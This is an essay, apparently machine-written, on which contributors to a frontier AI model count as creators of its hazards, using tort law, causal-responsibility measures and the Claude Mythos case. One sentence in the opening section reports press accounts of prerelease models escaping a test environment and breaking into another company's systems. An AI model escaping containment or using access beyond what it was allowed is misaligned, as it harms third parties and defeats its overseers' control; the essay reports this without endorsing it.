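# Which contributors to frontier AI count as creators of its hazards

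## What goes into a frontier model, and what creators owe that others do not

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. One company, the training firm, designs, trains and controls each model. The firm rents chips, raises money, uses methods that outside researchers published, gets data from many sources and relies on the skill of its staff. Anyone whose product, money, work or data helps produce a frontier model is a contributor to it.

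Many people hold that whoever creates a danger has a stronger duty to disclose it to the public than someone who merely knows about it. If they are right, how much a contributor to a frontier model must disclose depends partly on whether it counts as a creator of the model's hazards. The firm that trains the model surely does. It is much less clear whether the company that sold the chips does, or the academic whose published method went into the training code.

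Claude Mythos is a good test case. In April 2026 Anthropic, which trained the model, announced in its system card (a published report on abilities and safety tests) that it would not make Mythos generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. The worry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), was that hackers could use it to break into computer networks. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with guardrails. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest pair as a single underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. So the dangerous capability still exists, but most users have access only to the version with safeguards.

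Seven kinds of party contributed to Mythos: investors, chip makers, cloud providers, people who published methods and code, data suppliers, engineers and Anthropic. If one of them learns something alarming about the model that the public does not know, must that party do more than a decent stranger would?

A hazard is a thing or state of affairs that can cause harm (injury or loss), whether or not it has done so yet, so there is no need to wait for an attack before asking who created it. A model can also be a hazard before its release. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects press reports that prerelease OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

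### The making of a model

Money is the first input to a frontier model. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion. Their shares carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the holders of this stock are mainly "strategic business partners", while a company of the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust elects a majority of the board. Such investors see accounts and risk warnings, but they cannot vote on what Anthropic trains or releases, and owning shares does not by itself give them access to test results. Investors can still attach conditions to their money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets,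 according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Most of the money goes to computing. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and TSMC manufactures many of them. The chips are general inputs, sold for many uses. A chip that trains a language model can also run a weather forecast. The maker knows how many chips it sold and how fast they are, but when it sells to a cloud company, it may not know whose model they will train.

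A cloud provider houses the chips in data centers and rents them out for training and for running the finished model. Anthropic has promised to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. A provider can tell that a very large job is running, but that doesn't show it what the model is learning. Anthropic tells its investors, in passages that Lichtenberg quotes, that the cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and may gain insight into its operations. Such knowledge of Anthropic's business falls well short of knowing what Mythos can do to a bank's network.

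Training firms also use methods and software that others have released. Most large language models descend from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and volunteers and other companies maintain free software that the firms rely on. People who release such work give the same thing to everybody at once and see only what the training firm later chooses to publish. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so a researcher might be unable to find out whether her technique went into the model.

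*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes among data suppliers both platforms that collect their users' material and specialists that assemble and label large datasets. A supplier can inspect its own data but not the full mixture used in training, and often nobody can trace a given output back to a particular source. Still, some suppliers can guess better than others what the buyer wants the model to learn. A contractor who writes graded exercises in breaking into software has a rough idea, while someone who labels photographs of street signs does not.

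Engineers write the training code, choose the settings and build the tests. One engineer may be the first person to notice that a model can do something frightening, while another who has spent two years on data storage may learn about it from news reports. Both see the work from inside the firm, and few engineers can stop a release on their own.

The training firm combines all this. In the first and longest stage, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts text well. Further training turns the result into a usable assistant. The firm then tests it and decides whether anyone else may use it. Design control is this power to decide what the finished model will be like and whether to train or release it, and none of the other six roles includes it. The firm does not foresee everything, since training can produce abilities that nobody specifically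 asked for, but it can test for them. In September 2026 Anthropic published cybersecurity results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from its internal test suite, reporting the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Outsiders can run such tests on an unreleased model only if the training firm gives them access.

### One company in several roles

Several companies hold more than one of the seven roles. Google rents computing to Anthropic, resells Claude to its own cloud customers for a fee, held 13.4% of Anthropic when it went public, and trains a competing model, Gemini. Amazon held 14.6%, also rents computing to Anthropic and resells Claude, and trains its own Nova models. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC all bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the time of the public offering. Broadcom is also a lender, and Rijo reports that its $42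 billion of notes pay Anthropic's chip rent. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners who "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Anthropic is not unusual in this. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model makers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 actors. Google had the most ties, and ties were most concentrated in chips and computing. Some investments were circular, with money passing from company to company and back to the first. The map leaves out private deals, covers the big model makers best, and tracks organizations, so it doesn't show individual engineers.

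A duty that arises from what a company did must therefore attach to its role in a particular model rather than to the company as a whole. Google may be a creator of Gemini's hazards but only rent out computing for Mythos. Still, what a company learns in one role can affect what it can claim not to know in the other. A data-center company that has never trained a model can truthfully say it doesn't know what its customers' models might do. Google would find that harder to say, because it trains similar models and has seen the results of testing them.

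### Why making a hazard adds to the duty

Under US common law, which judges make case by case, a stranger who sees someone in danger generally has no duty to help or even to warn them. Bachar (2024), in *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, quotes an 1898 New Hampshire case in which the court imagined a man beside a railroad who sees a two-year-old on the track and an oncoming car. The man could lift the child away in complete safety, but he owes no damages if he does nothing.

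A person whose own conduct has created a danger may have a duty to reduce it, even if he did nothing wrong. This duty appears in two provisions of the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the US law of civil wrongs, which courts may adopt or reject. Section 321 of the Second Restatement, quoted in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Domagala v. Rolland* (2011), covers someone who acts and afterwards "realizes or should realize" that the act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm. He must then use reasonable care to keep the risk from taking effect, even if he had no reason to expect it when he acted. Section 39 of the Third Restatement, published in 2012, applies to earlier conduct, "even though not tortious", that creates a continuing risk of physical harm. It requires reasonable care to prevent or minimize the harm, provided that the harm is of a type characteristic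 of the conduct.

Engstrom, reviewing work on this rule for the law site Jotwell in 2025, adapts an example from the First Restatement. On Friday, Mel lends his car to his neighbor Fielding, reasonably believing that it is in good repair. That evening, Mel's wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish. Mel doesn't tell Fielding, and on Saturday the brakes fail and Fielding is injured. Mel was blameless when he lent the car, but once he heard about the brakes, he had a duty to call Fielding and warn him.

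A second neighbor, who has Fielding's number, happens to be in the kitchen when Mel's wife speaks. Most people would think badly of this neighbor for keeping quiet, but under the ordinary rule she has no legal duty to Fielding. She knows what Mel knows and could call just as easily, so the only difference between them is that Mel lent the car.

In *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025) count thirty-one jurisdictions that have adopted the rule, but find that courts often fail to mention it in cases where it plainly applies. Engstrom, citing a draft of their article, notes that no jurisdiction except Texas and West Virginia has as many as ten cases relying on the rule. Other courts have rejected section 321 outright as vague and too broad.

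The Minnesota Supreme Court was among the courts that declined to adopt it, but it still held that a person whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk owes reasonable care under general negligence law, and that reasonable care may include a warning. In that case, Eric Rolland was shaking a jammed bucket that hung from his loader by one pin. Bradley Domagala came over to help, freed the second lever and lost three toes. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a guest dived off an anchored boat into shallow water. The boat owner had no duty to warn, because the danger came from the guest's dive, not from anchoring the boat in the shallows.

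A court can therefore reject the section and still accept the principle. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick 2019) goes further and treats duties that arise from earlier risk-creating conduct as conventional negligence, not a special category. Whether a duty exists then depends almost entirely on what "create" means. Stapleton (2009) observed that the drafters of the Third Restatement used "creating a risk" to mark where a duty in negligence begins, and that this line only appeared clear. A chip maker will naturally argue that it did not create the risk.

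Three moral reasons underlie the law. The first is that the creator imposed the risk. The people whose networks Mythos could break into did not face that risk until somebody built Mythos, and nobody asked them. This holds even if the creator was careful. The torts scholar Fleming James, whom Bachar quotes, described a person's duty to limit "risks which society gives him a privilege to create". The second reason is that the creator can withhold the product, repair it or add safeguards. The third is that the creator usually has the best evidence, because it ran the tests and keeps the records.

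One of these reasons can apply without the others. In *Tarasoff*, the 1976 California case that Bachar takes as her model, a psychologist knew that his patient meant to kill a particular woman. He had not created the danger, but the court held that the special relationship between therapist and patient required a therapist in his position to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Bachar would extend a legal duty to others who hold credible, nonpublic information and stand in a special position, such as a former employer who knows about a serial harasser. She thinks mere colleagues may owe only a moral duty. On her view, a cloud provider that happened to find proof of a dangerous capability might well have to disclose it, even if the provider did not count as a creator of the hazard.

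Someone who knows about a hazard sometimes has a duty to warn others, but that duty is smaller than a creator's. If an outside hacker somehow learned more about Mythos than Anthropic knows, perhaps he ought to tell someone. It would be strange to also require him to set up a testing program and publish revised findings every few months, but it would be reasonable to ask that of Anthropic. A creator's evidence and control help explain why it can do so much, but it has a duty to do so because it put others at risk.

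### What the creator-level duty contains

The creator-level disclosure duty is to investigate the hazard, inform the people exposed to it, and keep that information up to date. Neither Restatement section lists these three parts in that form, but each part has some basis in the wording.

The duty to investigate comes from the words "should realize". A person who would have discovered the risk with ordinary attention is not excused because he never looked. For a training firm, ordinary attention plausibly includes testing a new model for the dangers that its predecessors showed. The kitchen neighbor has no comparable duty to go out and inspect the brakes.

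Reasonable care includes telling people about a danger, and what it requires depends on the facts. The *Tarasoff* court mentioned warning the victim, notifying the police or taking other steps that the circumstances require. A sensible creator of a model that finds software flaws might first tell the people who can repair them, and describe the general danger to the public without publishing instructions for an attack. The duty is to inform people who can protect themselves or others, and it does not require publishing everything.

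Creators owe updates because the risk continues. Similarly, a seller whose product turns out to be dangerous after sale has a limited duty to warn of a significant risk, as Engstrom explains in a Jotwell review. In AI, a single announcement by Anthropic in April would have been out of date by September 2026. In that month's system card, Anthropic linked one of its assessments to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and referred readers to a risk report from August.

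The moral duty is wider than the legal duty it comes from, because sections 321 and 39 concern physical harm and a model's worst damage may be to money or data. A defendant who owes a duty of care but acted reasonably has met that duty and is not liable for breaching it.

A harder difficulty is that Mythos had many contributors, whereas Mel lent the car by himself and Rolland alone was shaking the bucket. Each contributor to Mythos made a causal contribution, meaning that its act played some part in bringing the model about, whatever it knew or intended. Formal measures of causation try to capture how large that part was. A moral contribution is a causal contribution of a kind that makes the contributor answerable for the outcome. If courts read "create" to cover every causal contribution, the heavy duty would fall even on the street-sign labeler. If they read it very narrowly, each contributor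 can blame the next. Dennis Thompson and Helen Nissenbaum discussed this as the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Statutes can settle who is covered by defining "developer", but a definition does not show who ought to fall under it.

An illustration to section 39, which Engstrom quotes, addresses part of the problem. Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, upset by the result, falls down the stairs on the way out. Bill is a factual cause of the fall, but he has no duty under the section to come to Mike's aid, because falling down stairs is not a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game. It is much less obvious whether a cyberattack is a characteristic risk of selling chips or of financing a company that trains models.

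## Measuring how much each contributor caused

Before we can settle whether a cyberattack is a characteristic risk of selling chips, we need to answer the simpler, purely causal question of how much the chips contributed to the model's creation. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed several ways to answer it, the later ones mostly to handle cases that earlier ones got wrong.

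One small example can illustrate all of the measures. Suppose a single company, C, makes the only chips that can train a frontier model. C supplies three firms, and each of them trains one. Any one of these firms would be enough for a frontier model to exist, but without C there would be none. The real industry is more complicated, partly because chip buyers usually have some choice of supplier, but this example is small enough to work through by hand.

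### Who counts as a cause

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) defines a but-for cause as an action without which the outcome would not have occurred. C, the chip maker, passes this test because no frontier model would exist without its chips. Each of the three firms fails it because the other two would have trained their models anyway. The test therefore implies that the chip maker is a cause of there being a frontier model and that the three companies that each built one are not, which can't be right.

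One way out is to apply the test to groups. If none of the three firms had trained, there would be no frontier model, and no smaller group of firms could have made that difference. The three together are therefore a but-for cause. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) proves that a group's actions cause an outcome, in a sense that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined, if and only if the group had a strategy for preventing it while everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. C alone could have prevented frontier AI, while the firms could have done so only if all three had held back. Applying the test to groups still doesn't measure Firm 1's own contribution.

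The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed a test for this sort of case. Under his NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without it. C's supplying chips and Firm 1's training are together enough for a frontier model to exist. The chips alone would not produce one, so Firm 1 is a cause. The same argument works for each of the other firms and for C.

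In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern complains that Wright never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's own cases, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking seem to form a sufficient set for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of it even though David killed her. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that the first two events were already sufficient without this condition, since Pamela dies either way. It is also hard to know where to stop adding conditions, such as Pamela not being immune to the poison and nobody giving her an antidote. Somebody listing what was sufficient for a frontier model would have the same trouble deciding whether to include the power supply, the absence of a court order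 and the engineers' decision not to resign.

Another of Wright's cases is closer to the sale of chips. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The first defendant is a cause, because 13 units alone would have done no harm. Halpern shows that whether the second is also a cause depends on what the first could have done instead. If the first could discharge only 15 units or none, the second is not a cause. If the first could have discharged 4, the second is a cause, because 4 units alone are harmless but the combined 17 are not. Similarly, if a firm that needs 14,000 chips to build a model buys 15,000 from one maker and 13,000 from another, whether the second maker helped to cause the model depends on whether the first could have delivered only part of its order.

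Halpern's remedy is to specify a causal model in advance, listing the variables, the values each can take, and equations showing how some depend on others. An act then counts as a cause only relative to a given model, and people who disagree must argue about which model describes the situation better. Halpern regards this as an advantage, and I think most readers of a contested lawsuit would agree that the choice of model is at least the right thing to argue about.

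### How much of a cause

The NESS test counts the training firms as causes again, but it gives the same status to C and to anyone else who supplied something the model needed, so it can't distinguish a creator from the other contributors. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* treats causation as a matter of degree. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

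Their main example is an election. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, no single vote makes the difference. Five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters scores 1. If Mr. B wins 1001–0, each voter scores 1/501.

The existence of a frontier model depends on C without any other change, so k is 0 and C scores 1. It depends on firm 1 only if firms 2 and 3 both drop out, so k is 2 and firm 1 scores 1/3. Firms 2 and 3 each score 1/3 for the same reason.

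Firm 1 scores 1/3 even though it trained a frontier model, while C scores 1 for selling it chips, because the score is lower when others could have filled the same role. There were two spare trainers but no spare chip maker. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) describes how the same measure is used to check computer hardware. If a design must answer each request at least once and in fact answers it three times, each answer scores 1/3. Engineers like low scores because they show that the design would still work if a part failed.

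Firm 1 would score 1 if it did exactly the same work in a world without rivals. If three more companies began to supply equally good chips to everyone, C's score would fall from 1 to 1/4, below the training firms' scores, even though C had done nothing differently. A low score is therefore not evidence that a firm did little, and it doesn't settle whether "someone else would have done it" is a good excuse.

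Chockler and Halpern cite the standard principle of American tort law that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink merely because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at Ned's $100 bottle, the rocks hit together, and either would have broken it. Each child scores 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Under joint and several liability, however, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

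The score also depends on how much detail the causal model includes. Suppose Suzy's rock gets there first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. A model that includes only who threw gives each of them 1/2. One that also includes whose rock hit gives Billy 0 and Suzy either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we allow an imaginary situation in which Billy's accurate throw misses. The same would happen with the training firms if Firm 1 finished first and we asked who brought the first frontier model into existence. The two slower firms would drop to 0, and Firm 1 would score 1 or 1/3, depending on which imaginary situations we allow.

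Size affects a contributor's score less than one might expect. In one of Halpern's variants, one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. If the first voter could have split the block, the second still scores 1/2, since an even split would have left the decision to the single vote. A supplier of one small dataset could get a fairly high score for the same reason. Halpern suggests possible corrections, such as counting how many different changes would make an act decisive, or giving the variables weights, which someone would have to choose.

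Such choices can greatly change the results. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated the card game Goofspiel and corrected what they considered two defects in existing definitions of cause. The corrections changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method.

### What the contributor could have known

Calculating degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define a second measure, degree of blame, for people who had to act without knowing them. It is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they consider possible.

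In a hypothetical firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, one rifle holds a live round, the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought he was as likely as anyone else to have the live round, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Sellers of general inputs can be in the same position as the marksmen. Suppose that ten dealers each sell a batch of chips to a buyer they cannot identify, and exactly one buyer is training a dangerous model that it could not train without those chips. Only one dealer caused the model, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

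Uncertainty about rivals, by contrast, raises a firm's degree of blame, because the firm cannot count on them to train anyway. Suppose that Firm 1 is sure of its chips but thinks each of the other two firms is as likely to stay out as to train. It has a 1/4 chance of being alone and scoring 1, a 1/2 chance of having one rival and scoring 1/2, and a 1/4 chance of having two and scoring 1/3. Its degree of blame is therefore 7/12, well above the 1/3 it scores once all three have trained.

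Blame in this sense can be zero if a person never considers the danger. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 when calculated from what the doctor believed. A lawyer for the family would argue that the side effect was in the medical literature and that the doctor should have checked. Using the beliefs the doctor should have had makes the degree of blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court needs some other basis for choosing between them. Section 321 of the Second Restatement covers both cases, because it applies to someone who "realizes or should realize" the risk.

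### Dividing up the whole

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. They add up to 2 in the chip example and 6 in the 6–5 election. They also don't distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election from one of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Both score 1, although the second has some reason to object that ninety-nine others did the same. Chockler and Halpern noticed this and mentioned that Halpern was working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that used the Shapley value.

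The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among the players. If the contributors arrive one at a time, the one whose arrival completes the outcome gets the credit. Each contributor's share is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which it gets the credit. The only voter in a 1–0 election gets a share of 1, each winning voter in the 100–99 election gets 1/100, and each voter in the 11–0 election gets 1/11.

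C and the three firms can arrive in 24 orders. C completes the outcome if at least one firm is already there, which happens in every order except the six in which C comes first. Its share is therefore 18/24, or 3/4. Each firm completes the outcome only if C arrives first and that firm arrives second. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each firm's share is 1/12. The four shares add up to 1.

These shares depend on who counts as a separate player. If C bought Firm 1, the merged company could produce a frontier model without anyone else. Its share would be 1, up from the combined 5/6 that C and Firm 1 had before the merger, and the shares of firms 2 and 3 would fall to 0 even though they still trained their models. This makes the shares awkward to use in an industry where one company can hold several roles. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed their own measures to prevent a related trick,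 in which an agent lowers its score by taking more actions that would all have to change before the outcome did. Without such a rule, a firm could lower its measured responsibility by training a second dangerous model as a backup.

### The outcome decides the ranking

So far the outcome has been that some frontier model exists. If the outcome is instead that Firm 1's model exists, the other two firms contribute nothing. C's chips and Firm 1's training are both necessary, so C and Firm 1 each score 1. Each arrives after the other in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley share of 1/2.

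| | Chip maker C | Firm 1 | Firms 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A frontier model exists** | | | |
| But-for cause | yes | no | no |
| NESS cause | yes | yes | yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley share | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| **Firm 1's model exists** | | | |
| But-for cause | yes | yes | no |
| NESS cause | yes | yes | no |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
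| Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The contributors' actions are the same in both halves of the table, and only the description of the outcome differs. Under the first description, one firm's model can substitute for another's, so each training firm has substitutes but the chip maker, C, does not. The second description rules out those substitutes. Choosing the description is therefore enough to make the chip maker look nine times as important as a training firm, or equally important.

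The first description is right for some purposes. A government that wanted to know who could stop frontier AI altogether should care that C has no substitute. The second description fits a duty to disclose better, because the hazard people need to hear about is normally a particular model with particular abilities. The public wants to know what Mythos can do, and the existence of other frontier models doesn't answer that question.

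But under the second description the chip maker and the training firm tie, and adding more contributors doesn't break the tie. If a model needed all seven kinds of party that contributed to Mythos, and none had a substitute, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/7. Both measures treat all indispensable contributors alike, so they cannot be used to show that the party that designed the model is its creator and the party that rented out the building is not.

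### Computing power, algorithms and data

Nobody can do this calculation for a real model, because nobody knows what would have happened without each contributor. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how much of the general improvement in AI comes from each kind of input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs: compute (the amount of computation used in training), algorithms and data.

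*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) contains the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improved, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted text. They fitted an equation relating a model's error to its size, amount of training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months). Between 2014 and 2023, the improvement in algorithms was equivalent to multiplying compute by 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million-fold.

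Ho and colleagues also did a Shapley analysis, with inputs as the players. Scaling up compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5–40%. The split depended on which two models they compared. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM network, and about 5% from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019.

A data supplier's share is hard to find in these figures. The analysis counted more text as part of scaling up compute, and it counted better text as part of the improvement in algorithms because its equation could not separate better data from better use of data. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this, and warned that compute and algorithms had improved together, which made the two hard to disentangle.

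In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and removed one algorithmic innovation at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations saved little. Multiplying the separate savings together predicted a 21.7-fold gain in compute efficiency over an LSTM, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so the savings overlapped.

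They then compared designs at different scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and they extrapolated it to 352-fold at 2023 compute levels. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data together made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

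If Gundlach and colleagues are right, even the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older design is used as the baseline. They imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

Others attribute much of the progress to data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the general argument and attributes even recent advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, partly to data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han do not conclude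 that work on recipes mattered less, because they think its main value was making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot show.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since called "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer and suggested that most of it may be better data. He also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 equation assumed that every firm had equally good methods on a given date. Correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess is now that software improves efficiency about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models that catch up with earlier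 ones.

Better measurements would narrow these ranges, but they could not fully separate contributions that multiply each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year, and that compute and algorithms together have raised "effective compute" about 10-fold a year, so algorithms account for a factor of about 2.5. If we start with one unit of effective compute and compute grows first, it takes the total from 1 to 4, which is a third of the 9 units gained. If algorithms improve first, compute takes the total from 2.5 to 10, which is five-sixths of the gain. The Shapley value averages the two shares and gives compute 58%. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it does not measure progress that compute made alone.

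Researchers usually credit compute with the gains a scaling law predicts and call the remainder algorithmic progress, much as economists measure productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this method goes wrong if the algorithms help mainly at large scale. In its extreme example, better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so progress stops when compute stops growing.

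### From inputs to people

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest to estimating training companies' share. They related the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to training compute, release date and the company that made each model. They used a Shapley analysis to divide up the differences in performance. Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation. Company effects explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample, and shared algorithmic progress between 3% and 10%. Much of the rest was specific to individual models, and even within one company some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others.

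Compute accounted for most of the performance of frontier models. Its share was 77% for a version of Meta's Llama, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last part.

The 88% compute share for GPT-4.5 includes the contributions of the companies that designed and manufactured the chips, the cloud provider that ran them, the investors who paid, and OpenAI, which decided how large the training run would be, so it can't be credited to chip makers alone. The company share covers only what OpenAI did better or worse than others with the same compute. A firm that made its model dangerous simply by making it enormous would therefore appear from these figures to have been hardly involved.

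Explaining why models vary is also different from explaining why they exist. If every firm had used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the variation in their models' scores, even though no firm could have trained a model without it.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains at 2023 levels of compute. At very small scale, the same change gave only a few-fold improvement. The apparent contribution of the transformer's inventors grew each year because other people bought more chips, and it would be bizarre if the inventors' duty to warn the public had grown with it.

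All these estimates concern scores on general tests, and none measures the ability to break into a bank's network. Patel and Han add that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment left out. Still, if frontier progress depends as heavily on compute as the estimates suggest, whoever can withhold compute can probably slow it down. That power matters to what we might ask of a cloud provider or a chip maker, but it is not evidence that either knew what a customer was building.

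Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out of both measures what a person intended and what else that person could have done, though they think nobody can settle a moral question without knowing these things. For example, they say President Truman was certainly partly responsible, and to blame in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But to decide whether he acted wrongly, they say, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

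## When causing part of a hazard makes a contributor answerable for it

People are not answerable for everything that would not have happened without them. Suppose a man ducks out of the way of an oncoming car and it hits the woman standing behind him. His ducking helps explain her injury, but he did not injure her. Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, contrast him with a driver who swerves to miss a child and runs over someone's foot. The driver did harm that person, though he was fully justified. Whether someone did harm is therefore a separate question from whether they acted wrongly, and showing that the injury would not have happened without them settles neither question.

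Philosophers disagree about what makes someone who causally contributes to a harm morally answerable for it. We can compare their accounts by applying each to the same case. Suppose a cloud host rents machines to a firm, which uses them to train a model that can break into banks' networks. The host rents the same machines on the same terms to film studios and drug companies. It knows who the firm is, how large the job is and what the firm has said publicly about the risks, but it has no say in the model's design. Months later, thieves use the model to rob a bank.

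### Doing harm and enabling it

Barry and Øverland distinguish doing harm from allowing it and enabling it, as Woollard (2019) explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. On their account, a person clearly does harm if she is relevant to it through something she did and an intact causal process links her action to the harm. If Sue pushes a cart that rolls downhill and injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she merely fails to put a rock in its way, neither condition holds and she allows the harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, she has acted, but no such process runs from her through the cart to Bill, so Barry and Øverland say she enables the harm.

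When a second agent is involved, enabling an outcome means supplying or removing something so that this agent can bring it about. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry 2019) gives the example of a country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorize its people. The seller contributes to the terror by enabling it, and Barry thinks that knowingly giving others the means of doing harm is a particularly bad way to contribute. The cloud host is like this seller but knows much less about what its customer will do.

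On this view, enablers must give up more than bystanders, but less than doers, to protect people in danger. An enabler's victim, unlike a bystander's, can complain that she would be fine if the enabler had not been around. Doers owe the most because they have more control over whether anyone gets hurt. The host would therefore owe more than a stranger and less than the training firm, which seems about right.

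The test is harder to apply to computing. In simple cases, Barry and Øverland's causal process is a transfer of energy or a release of stored energy. Woollard objects that a wedding, an online donation or a new law can be part of an intact sequence without any such transfer or release. With a frontier model, nearly all the energy flows through the host's building, while the people who decide what the model will be like contribute little more than keystrokes. Taken literally, the energy test would wrongly make the host the doer and the training firm the enabler. Barry and Øverland did not mean it to cover such cases, so the reason for calling the host an enabler is that it resembles the arms seller.

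Woollard also doubts that everyone who removes a barrier is an enabler. A boulder is rolling toward Victor, and a parked car would stop it. If the car is Victor's own and Bob drives it away, Woollard thinks Bob harms Victor. A contributor that disabled a bank's own defenses might be a doer for the same reason, but our host only rents out machines and removes nobody's protection.

### What people expect of enablers

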